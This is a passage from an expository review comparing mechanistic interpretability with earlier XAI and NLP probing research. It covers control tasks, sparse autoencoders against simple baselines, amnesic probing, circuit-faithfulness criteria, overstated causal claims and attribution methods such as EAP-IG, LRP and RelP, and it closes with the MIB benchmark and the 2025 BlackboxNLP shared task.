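The three probes have nearly identical accuracy, but the large one can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't reliably help.

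Selectivity can even reverse a conclusion drawn from accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making words easier to identify.

Other NLP researchers soon found fault with the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has only one label in the control task. The best possible model for the control task therefore only has to memorise labels, which makes the task rather trivial and not much like real language. The paper agrees that probes need controls, so by 2020 NLP researchers had moved on from whether to use them to how to build them.

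It's less clear how much MI researchers lost by joining this discussion late. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that recent MI work has focused on linear probes, which do comparatively well on selectivity. A researcher who used a linear probe without having read Hewitt and Liang would have avoided the worst of the problem by luck. Some of it would have remained, since even their linear probe learned 71.2% of the meaningless labels.

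Testing methods on random networks is a better example of a lesson learned twice. NLP researchers were using random networks to check probes by 2018, but it took until 2025 for Thomas Heap and colleagues to report that SAEs trained on randomly initialised Transformers can yield features that score about as well for interpretability as features from trained Transformers.

MI researchers now teach control tasks to each other. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains them along with the selectivity formula. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe might learn only how early an activation comes.

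To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled data. All 50 probes in their main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

MI researchers put a great deal of work into SAEs after 2023. If they could have learned from older research not to, much of that work would have been wasted.

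In early 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reported poor results for SAEs when it compared them with simpler tools for detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. It used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from the labels on existing SAE features, so an SAE supposedly represented every one of them.

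For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model wrote examples that contained it. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included deliberately difficult negative examples, which used an ambiguous word in the wrong sense.

For steering, another model judged each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

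$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 overall, but any zero makes the overall score zero. A model that rambles about the bridge and ignores the question therefore gets no credit.

Prompting the model to include the concept was the best way to steer it, averaging about 0.89, compared with 0.24 for adding a difference-in-means vector and 0.17 for SAEs. For detection, difference in means scored 0.94 and SAEs 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive at either task.

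Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features make better inputs for probes than raw activations do. They used 113 datasets and focused on conditions where interpretable features ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but when the researchers added them to a collection of ordinary methods and chose among all the methods, the results did not consistently improve.

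In a report led by Lewis Smith, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how well SAEs detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and a probe that used about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

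Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) replied that these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. They argued that SAEs may be poor at acting on known concepts but are good at discovering unknown ones. A researcher can train a probe for harmful intent only after identifying harmful intent as something to look for.

This distinction is fair, and it fits the original reason for using sparse dictionaries. But SAEs still need to beat other ways of finding unexpected patterns in text, such as clustering, topic models or asking a language model to read a sample and suggest some.

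*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) suggests that AxBench underestimated SAEs for another reason. AxBench's concept labels came from an automatic pipeline, and a feature with the wrong label will steer badly. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, but didn't match prompting.

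However, their procedure requires labelled data, which removes much of the original attraction, because a researcher with labelled data could train a probe or compute a difference in means instead. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered out features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels. Their result is good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but weaker evidence that an SAE will have a usable feature for whatever concept someone needs.

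### Ignorance or ordinary failure

Little in the older literature predicted these disappointments, so it is hard to blame them on the separation. Sparse dictionaries had worked reasonably well on word vectors, and the main SAE papers of 2023 cited that research. Locatello's 2019 proof showed that an unsupervised method might recover the wrong factors, but it didn't imply that SAEs would do worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful prompts. An MI researcher who had read every BlackboxNLP paper would still have had to run the experiment, and Wu and colleagues say that before AxBench there was no benchmark for comparing all these methods directly.

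The separation might explain why well over a year passed between the first popular SAE papers and the large comparisons with linear probes in 2025. Anyone who knew the probing literature well would have thought of a linear probe as the first baseline to beat. The data for the comparison was also cheap, since 144 training examples cost less than a cent at the prices Wu and colleagues report.

There are innocent explanations for some of that time. The SAEs that AxBench tested came out only in 2024, and many researchers wanted SAEs to break a model into parts, not to classify prompts. Researchers inside the field also raised the issue themselves. Nanda, whose guides critics blame for leaving out the older literature, co-authored both Kantamneni's study and the DeepMind report.

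## Whether the standards of evidence differ in practice

Defenders of MI say its researchers demand causal evidence, whereas older work accepted a correlation or a plausible picture. Published experiments are a better guide to whether this is true than philosophical criteria for mechanistic explanation, which only describe what researchers ought to do.

Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2023 review of XAI by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one paper in three evaluated its explanations only with anecdotal evidence. But by 2019, XAI researchers could test a saliency map by randomising the model's weights, deleting the highlighted pixels, or retraining the model without those pixels to see how much worse it got. NLP researchers were also testing whether a model used the information that a probe had found.

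### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a model's activations and checked whether the model still predicted words as well as before. If it did, the model probably wasn't using the property, however easily a probe could read it. They removed the property in three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activation $h$. Call the probe's direction $w$.
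2. Subtract the part of each activation that lies along $w$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

For example, if $w$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $h$ is (2, 1), the new activation is (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with $w$ is zero, so the first probe gets no information from it. With more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label.

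Removing anything from an activation might hurt the model's performance, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its final stage. If performance recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the drop.

They tested BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before they removed anything:

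| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

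Removing information about parts of speech clearly hurt BERT. It often put nouns and verbs where small grammatical words belonged, so that "and", "of" and "a" became "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences. But a probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, and removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the property mattered. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase results don't depend on the correlation.

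The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. To remove them, the researchers had to take out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions reduced accuracy nearly as much. When they repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, so that BERT had to guess it from context as it mostly does in training, both kinds of removal left the same accuracy, 4.67%. By the researchers' own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations at this stage.

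Elazar and colleagues pointed out that their method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and that a probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property. They cautioned readers about causal interpretations. Their paper appeared in June 2020, three months after the first Circuits article.

### The indirect-object circuit

Amnesic probing can show that a property matters, but not how the model uses it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour of GPT-2 small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The model assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the other one in 99.3% of such sentences.

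They traced this to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Most of these heads matter at only one position in the sentence, so the circuit makes up just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name. The researchers found these heads using path patching, a form of activation patching that follows a head's effect along chosen routes through the model. They presented it as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis.

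They also proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, because explanations of models can easily mislead. They cited earlier criticism from NLP on this point, including a 2019 paper arguing that attention maps are not explanations.

Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. $F$ is the average amount by which the right name's score exceeds the wrong name's. The researchers ran the circuit alone by replacing the activations of all other heads with averages from similar sentences containing three unrelated names. $K$ is a set of components that they knocked out in the same way, $v$ is a single component, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$.

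| Criterion | What it requires | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit does the task about as well as the model | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ is small | 0.46, compared with the model's score of 3.56 |
| Completeness | The circuit and the model stay alike when both lose the same parts | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$ is small for every $K$ in $C$ | Small for random sets and whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets chosen to make it large |
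| Minimality | Every component matters in some situation | $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$ is large for some $K$ | At least 1% of the model's score for every component |

*Faithfulness* here only compares the circuit's performance with the model's, and the circuit achieves 87% of the model's score. Sundararajan and colleagues used *completeness* in 2017 for a different property, which requires attribution scores to add up to the total change in the output.

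Completeness is meant to catch backup mechanisms. Suppose a model has two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit containing one copy does the task perfectly, so it is faithful. But if the researcher knocks out that copy in both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer do the task, while the model still can because it has the other copy.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they knocked out the main heads that copy the name. The score fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

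"Interpretability in the Wild" compared its circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and some heads that work against the right answer. The simpler circuit was more faithful than the full one, coming within 0.1 of the model's score. It did much worse on the easier completeness tests, which the full circuit passed. On the hardest test, in which a search picked the most damaging sets of components, both circuits did about equally badly.

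The researchers also used the circuit to design inputs that would confuse the model. The circuit relies on detecting which name appears twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence instead repeated the name that was already duplicated, this happened 0.4% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

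The tests Wang and colleagues ran on their circuit are the best support for the defenders' claim about standards. Vig and colleagues had already checked whether a few attention heads could account for the effect of all the heads, which is close to a test of faithfulness. The tests of completeness and minimality went further, and Wang and colleagues reported that their own circuit failed the hardest completeness test. They also listed checks they had skipped for lack of time.

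However, even a perfectly faithful circuit may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found 85 circuits in one tiny network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

Later MI researchers have not applied such criteria consistently. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, MI still lacks standard evaluations, and papers often report hand-picked examples and omit simple baselines. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a shared checklist that includes necessity, sufficiency, new data, random baselines and stability. In a trial, an automated audit passed an explanation of a toy indirect-object circuit on most items but found no evidence that the result was stable across random seeds.

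### Claims that go beyond the experiments

A researcher can run a good causal experiment and still claim more than it shows. In February 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure how often this happens. They used Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, which they illustrated with a model that refuses harmful requests:

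- **Association.** Do certain activations predict that the model will refuse?
- **Intervention.** Does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- **Counterfactual.** On a particular prompt where the model complied, would a certain change have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. For each claim, the coders recorded the level of the method and the level that the wording implied. The codebook puts "encodes" at the third level, so "the model encodes X" is two levels too strong for a probe, which is a first-level method. Activation patching is a second-level method, so "the circuit" is one level too strong for it, because the phrase suggests that there is no other circuit.

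The study covered 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 coded them with human oversight, and then seven language models, including Opus 4.5, coded them independently. People defined the levels, reviewed the worked examples, and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Of those 43 claims, 84% needed no correction.

In the main coding, the wording of 53.5% of claims went beyond the evidence. Most of these were one level too high, but 12.4% of all claims were two levels too high. The average rate of overstatement was 64% for the 16 papers on circuit discovery, compared with 35% for seven papers on practical applications. Claims in abstracts were no worse than claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the problem.

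The exact share depends on some debatable choices. The coders gave "may encode" the same level as "encodes". When the researchers excused 12 claims that had failed only because of conventional phrases like "the circuit", the share fell to 47.0%. When Opus 4.5 coded the claims again with a fixed prompt, the share was 41.9%. The seven models' agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was just below the 0.6 target the researchers had set in advance.

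The word "encodes" is particularly hard to classify. The paper's codebook puts "X encodes Y" at the highest level of claim, but its closing checklist for authors treats it as a claim about association, the lowest level. If the researchers can read the word both ways, other authors probably do too.

Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that MI findings are untrustworthy. The rate measures how strongly a reader could interpret a paper's wording, not what the authors meant or whether the results were correct. One paper they use as an example claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its method did not support wording that strong, but several groups had independently replicated its findings.

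That warning is fair, and the data partly supports the defenders. About four in five of the claims rested on interventions, so the MI papers in this sample usually did run causal experiments. The researchers picked papers to cover the main methods, so the proportion may differ across the whole field. Circuit papers had a high rate because their language was so ambitious. But a standard of evidence also covers what researchers may conclude from their experiments, and in that respect MI practice looks much less strict than its defenders suggest. The study had no comparison group of XAI or earlier NLP papers, so it is unknown whether MI practice is any worse than older work.

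Lin and Liu (May 2026) make a related criticism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They want MI researchers to state the assumptions that their causal conclusions depend on, as economists normally do. For example, a researcher who patches a component usually assumes that the patch doesn't activate a dormant backup elsewhere.

A review of ten MI papers, including the one on the indirect-object circuit, found that none had a section stating its assumptions. Five treated a good result on a measure such as faithfulness as enough to support a causal claim, and three partly did. The two that did not were about flaws in existing methods.

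This is a small, hand-picked sample, and one person coded it. The researchers also report that none of a further 30 papers had such a section, but their two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have known what sections the papers had.

### Different audiences

For a doctor or a loan officer, the most important test of an explanation may be whether it leads to better decisions. A circuit could pass all of Wang and colleagues' tests without helping either of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that faithfulness may be unnecessary in some cases, such as when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output.

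A survey of 617 conference papers from 2023 and 2024 found that researchers rarely study the people their explanations are supposed to help. While 56% of the papers reported testing faithfulness, only 11% included a user study. Also, only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the papers by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. It recorded what the authors claimed to have done and did not judge whether they had done it well. A "faithfulness" test could therefore be anything from deleting a few pixels to a thorough set of interventions.

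Moshkovitz and colleagues also checked smaller samples of papers from two 2025 conferences. Faithfulness tests were claimed by 55% of the papers from ACL, the main language conference, and 62% of those from CVPR, a computer vision conference. About 20% of the papers in each sample had user studies, a higher share than in the main sample. These figures don't suggest a large gap in testing between language and vision, but each conference includes work from several communities.

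The researchers then surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, most of them academics. Of these, 71% had used feature attribution and 12% had used mechanistic interpretability. Half were making explanations for experts outside machine learning, and 29% for people with no special expertise. Many had more than one audience.

Of the respondents, 44% said they had checked that an explanation was correct by comparing it with expert knowledge, 38% by doing sanity checks, 35% by using a quantitative metric, and only 12% by running a user study. A further 24% had not checked, including five people who assumed the explanations were right because they were what they expected.

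This comes close to the reliance on plausibility that MI's defenders complain about. If a doctor agrees with a heat map, the map is plausible, but the model may still have used something else. However, the answers describe how people use explanation methods, and the researchers who develop those methods may have quite different standards. When choosing a method, 53% considered how easy it was to implement, and only 29% considered whether rigorous research supported it.

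MI researchers often write for other researchers, so it makes sense for them to put more effort into interventions than into user studies. But some also promise explanations that will help people oversee AI systems, and that promise needs testing on people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking whether people predict a model's behaviour better with an explanation than without one.

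These figures can't show which community is more rigorous, because Moshkovitz and colleagues don't report the results for MI papers separately. Of the 617 papers, about 117 were on MI. About 345 of the 617 claimed to test faithfulness and about 272 did not, and the MI papers could all be in either group without changing those totals. To compare the communities, someone would have to apply the same coding rules to MI, XAI and NLP papers from the same years, and read the experiments as well as the abstracts.

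## What has crossed between the communities since 2022

Since 2023, researchers have brought several methods from XAI into MI, and a few tools and goals from MI into XAI. Reference lists and acknowledgements usually show whether they knowingly borrowed a method or reinvented it.

### Scoring connections

Edges, the connections between a circuit's components, greatly outnumber the components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 32,491 edges, so testing each edge by activation patching is slow. ACDC, an automatic method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, patches edges in turn and deletes those that hardly affect the output.

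Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with attribution patching. If $e$ is the activation that passes along an edge, $x$ the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one, the edge's score is

$$\left\lvert \big(e(x') - e(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial e} \right\rvert$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest scores.

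Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand. EAP matched the known circuit best on two of them, and ACDC on the third. Yet on the one small model where they checked, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the activation patching effects they are meant to estimate. They acknowledged that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

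The edge attribution patching (EAP) paper credits attribution patching to Nanda and cites the 2019 pruning paper by Michel, Levy and Neubig. None of its 21 references is to a paper on saliency or input attribution. EAP's formula has a precursor in XAI, but it reached EAP through the MI community.

### Integrated gradients in circuits

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) noticed in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that EAP's formula is "essentially identical" to a version of gradient times input, which XAI researchers had already analysed and improved. They adopted the improvement, integrated gradients, and credited Sundararajan and colleagues. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five points on the path between the two prompts' word vectors.

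They compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The difference was large on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet". EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored an essential edge at the start of the model too low, while EAP-IG scored it highly. But on the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by real activation patching passed 80%.

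In the same month, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used integrated gradients to find circuits made of SAE features, again crediting the earlier work. It blended activations instead of prompts. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated some in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients was much more accurate.

They also used the circuits to make a classifier rely less on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person then inspected the features in its circuit and removed the ones that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after some retraining.

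A version of integrated gradients for components already existed, but neither group used it. Two of the three inventors of integrated gradients had published it with Dhamdhere in 2019 as conductance. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that EAP-IG is nearly the same method as conductance and that Hanna and colleagues "seemingly arrived at it independently".

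The two methods combine the steps differently. Suppose a component's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and then stays at 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change during that step, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. Arora and colleagues consider this a mistake in EAP-IG, though a harmless one if the activation changes at a steady rate. Hanna and colleagues knowingly borrowed integrated gradients, from 2017, and apparently reinvented most of conductance, from 2019.

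### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is another of XAI's established attribution methods. Sebastian Bach, Klaus-Robert Müller, Wojciech Samek and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to explain image classifiers. It shares out the model's output score among the inputs, one layer at a time:

1. Start with the score to be explained.
2. Divide it among the components one layer down, in proportion to what each contributed.
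3. Divide each component's share among its own inputs in the same way, and continue down to the input or to any layer of interest.

If component $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds component $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, the basic rule for its relevance $R_i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} \, R_j$$

Suppose an output is $3a_1 + 2a_2$, with $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$. The output is 8, so the share for $a_1$ is 6 and the share for $a_2$ is 2. If $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $a_2 = 2x_2$, where $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, then $x_1$ makes up three quarters of $a_1$ and its share is 4.5. The other 1.5 goes to $x_2$, along with the 2 from $a_2$, for a total of 3.5. The shares still add up to 8, a property called conservation.

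Gradient times input gives the same answer as LRP here because the example is linear, with slopes of 3 and 7. The two methods are closely related in other networks too. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution, describes one common form of LRP as a slightly modified gradient times input for image networks built from ReLUs.

They come apart in Transformers, where several operations break conservation. XAI researchers designed a rule for each:

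- **Normalisation.** These layers rescale an activation to a standard size, so doubling the activation changes almost nothing afterwards. Gradient times input is then close to zero, however important the activation is. The LRP rule treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- **Attention.** The attention weights also depend on the input. The rule treats them as constants, which makes the head linear.
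- **Multiplication.** Many recent models multiply pairs of numbers inside their MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between attention layers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but gradient times input gives 6 to each of them, or 12 altogether. The "half rule" gives each of them 3.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought these rules into MI. Relevance patching (RelP) is attribution patching with an LRP coefficient $\rho$ in place of the gradient:

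$$\big(h(x') - h(x)\big) \cdot \rho$$

Relevance patching (RelP) requires no more passes through the model than attribution patching. The researchers tested both methods on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models, using activation patching as the standard. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the activation patching results, compared with 0.956 for RelP. This example, which appears in the abstract, somewhat overstates RelP's advantage, since the gains for attention outputs were smaller. In another test, the SAE circuits identified by RelP were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps.

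Holding attention constant also makes RelP miss some effects. In an induction circuit, the previous-token head matters because its output changes where the induction head attends. RelP can't measure that contribution because it freezes the induction head's attention. Kramár and colleagues designed their softmax fix for this kind of effect, so combining it with RelP might be worthwhile.

The borrowing was open, and XAI researchers themselves brought the method into MI with that community's help. Oliver Eberle had helped write the 2022 paper that introduced the rules for attention and normalisation, and Nanda co-authored the new paper. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, from the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin, did some of the first experiments at the AI safety programme MATS.

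Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time, but kept the name RelP "for simplicity" rather than introduce another.

Arora and colleagues then used RelP to question the common belief in MI that single neurons are too messy to make good circuits. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of a small model's performance on subject-verb agreement, but fewer than 100 SAE features to explain most of it. Arora and colleagues got nearly perfect results with about 200 neurons in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They measured each neuron before the MLP layer mixes it with the others, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still had a slight advantage until they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, so an XAI method helped weaken one of the main arguments for SAEs.

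### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's best-known recent method also relies on making a model linear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other on a single prompt. A researcher builds one in three steps:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with a transcoder. This resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation.
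2. Run the prompt, then freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature drives each later one. With everything in between frozen, this is a matter of multiplying matrices.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for these graphs, gives the score for a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ as

$$f_s \, J \, g_t$$

where $f_s$ is the direction that the source writes, $g_t$ is the direction that the target reads, and $J$ describes how the frozen model carries a change from one place to the other. Multiplied by the source's activation, this is gradient times input once more. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an earlier paper that Nanda co-wrote, admits as much about its own method in a footnote, which mentions the "input-times-gradient" attribution of the explainability literature.

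The freezing step matches the LRP rules for attention and normalisation from 2022, and Arora and colleagues cite both as examples of the same approach. This is not enough to show that MI researchers borrowed the idea, because they could have reached it from their own work. In the attention-head formula that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021, the output is already linear once the attention weights are fixed.

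The graphs have held up reasonably well when others tried to reproduce them. Anthropic's researchers had traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found features for "Texas" as an intermediate step. Arora and colleagues found six groups of neurons in Llama that matched the steps in Anthropic's account. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activity of any group except the one for "state" changed the model's top answer.

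Other researchers soon adopted the method. Michael Hanna, first author on the EAP-IG paper, and Mateusz Piotrowski built an open-source library for it, which Anthropic released. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by people from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied attribution graphs to models that also process images, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used LRP to calculate a graph's edges. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applied the graphs to the linguists' older tool, the probe.

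### What XAI researchers took up

XAI researchers partly arrived at sparse dictionaries by themselves. In June 2023, a few months before the papers that made SAEs popular in MI, Thomas Fel and colleagues showed that the main ways of extracting concepts from an image classifier are all forms of dictionary learning. Each method approximates a table of activations $A$, with one row per image, as a product:

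$$A \approx U V$$

The rows of $V$ are the concepts, and $U$ records how much of each concept an image contains. The methods constrain these matrices differently. Clustering allows each image only one concept, principal component analysis requires the concepts to be at right angles, and non-negative matrix factorisation rules out negative numbers. An SAE fits the same scheme, but an encoder computes $U$, which is sparse. The two lines of work developed in parallel from the same mathematics. Fel later studied SAEs directly as a co-author of *Projecting Assumptions*.

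SemanticLens, from 2025, is closer to borrowing MI's aims. Maximilian Dreyer, Samek and colleagues take a component of a vision model, collect the images that activate it most strongly, and pass them to a second model such as CLIP. They average the resulting vectors to represent what the component responds to, and people can then search the components by typing a description. Their paper's title includes the phrase "mechanistic understanding". In the same year, Dreyer, Samek and others used LRP, which Samek co-invented, to prune language models and find circuits in them. Finding circuits is the MI community's central task.

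### A common benchmark

Researchers had so many ways to find circuits that they needed to compare them on equal terms. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, including Belinkov and Wiegreffe, built a benchmark for this in *MIB* (2025). Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing two-digit arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering school science questions.

One track is about finding circuits. Its basic measure is faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit $C$ recovers:

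$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and faithfulness is plotted against circuit size. CPR is the area under this curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might reach a faithfulness of 1.2, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD because the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

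Arora and colleagues later added RelP to the comparison for Llama 3.1. These are the average CMD scores:

| Method | Older method it builds on | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient times input | 0.08 |
| RelP | LRP | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | Integrated gradients | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | Integrated gradients | 0.16 |
| Random circuits | (none) | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average across all the models. On Llama, however, the plain gradient did at least as well as its more elaborate successors. RelP only ties with EAP on average, although Arora and colleagues call it the best attribution method on the benchmark. This comparison used whole attention heads and MLP layers, whereas Arora and colleagues had found RelP's clearest advantage with single neurons.

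Exact activation patching was not always the best method either. For indirect objects, it had the best CMD on GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen 2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02 or better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is slow. It also tests one edge at a time, which does not reliably predict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once.

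The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, using interchange interventions to check the location. For example, the carried digit is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If the method has found where the model stores that digit, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, did best in this track. It learns directions in the activations that make such swaps work. For the carried digit in Llama, 54% of its swaps gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers, compared with 47% for selected raw activation dimensions and 38% for selected SAE features. Nobody trained the SAE features for the task, which put them at some disadvantage, but the same was true of the raw dimensions.

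### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop turned the benchmark into an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to prune. Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training examples and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. Averaging did especially well on CPR and filtering on CMD, and the organisers declared no clear winner. Both teams had started from gradient scores with roots in XAI, so the progress came from using those scores more carefully.

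Only one team entered the track on variables. It added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search, which raised the success rate at changing which continent Llama assigned to a city from 75% to 83% or 84%. Arad and colleagues warned that methods like the more flexible of the team's two can find variables that aren't in the model, and compared this to the old problem of probes that memorise their labels. This time the warning came with the method, because Belinkov, one of the organisers, had already surveyed the problem with probes for NLP researchers.

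### Who still doesn't meet

MI and NLP researchers now publish in each other's venues. The EAP paper, by MI researchers, appeared at BlackboxNLP in 2024, and the EAP-IG paper, by NLP researchers, appeared at the ICML mechanistic interpretability workshop the same year. A lot of this exchange depends on Belinkov, who co-wrote the papers on EAP-IG, sparse feature circuits, the benchmark and the shared task.

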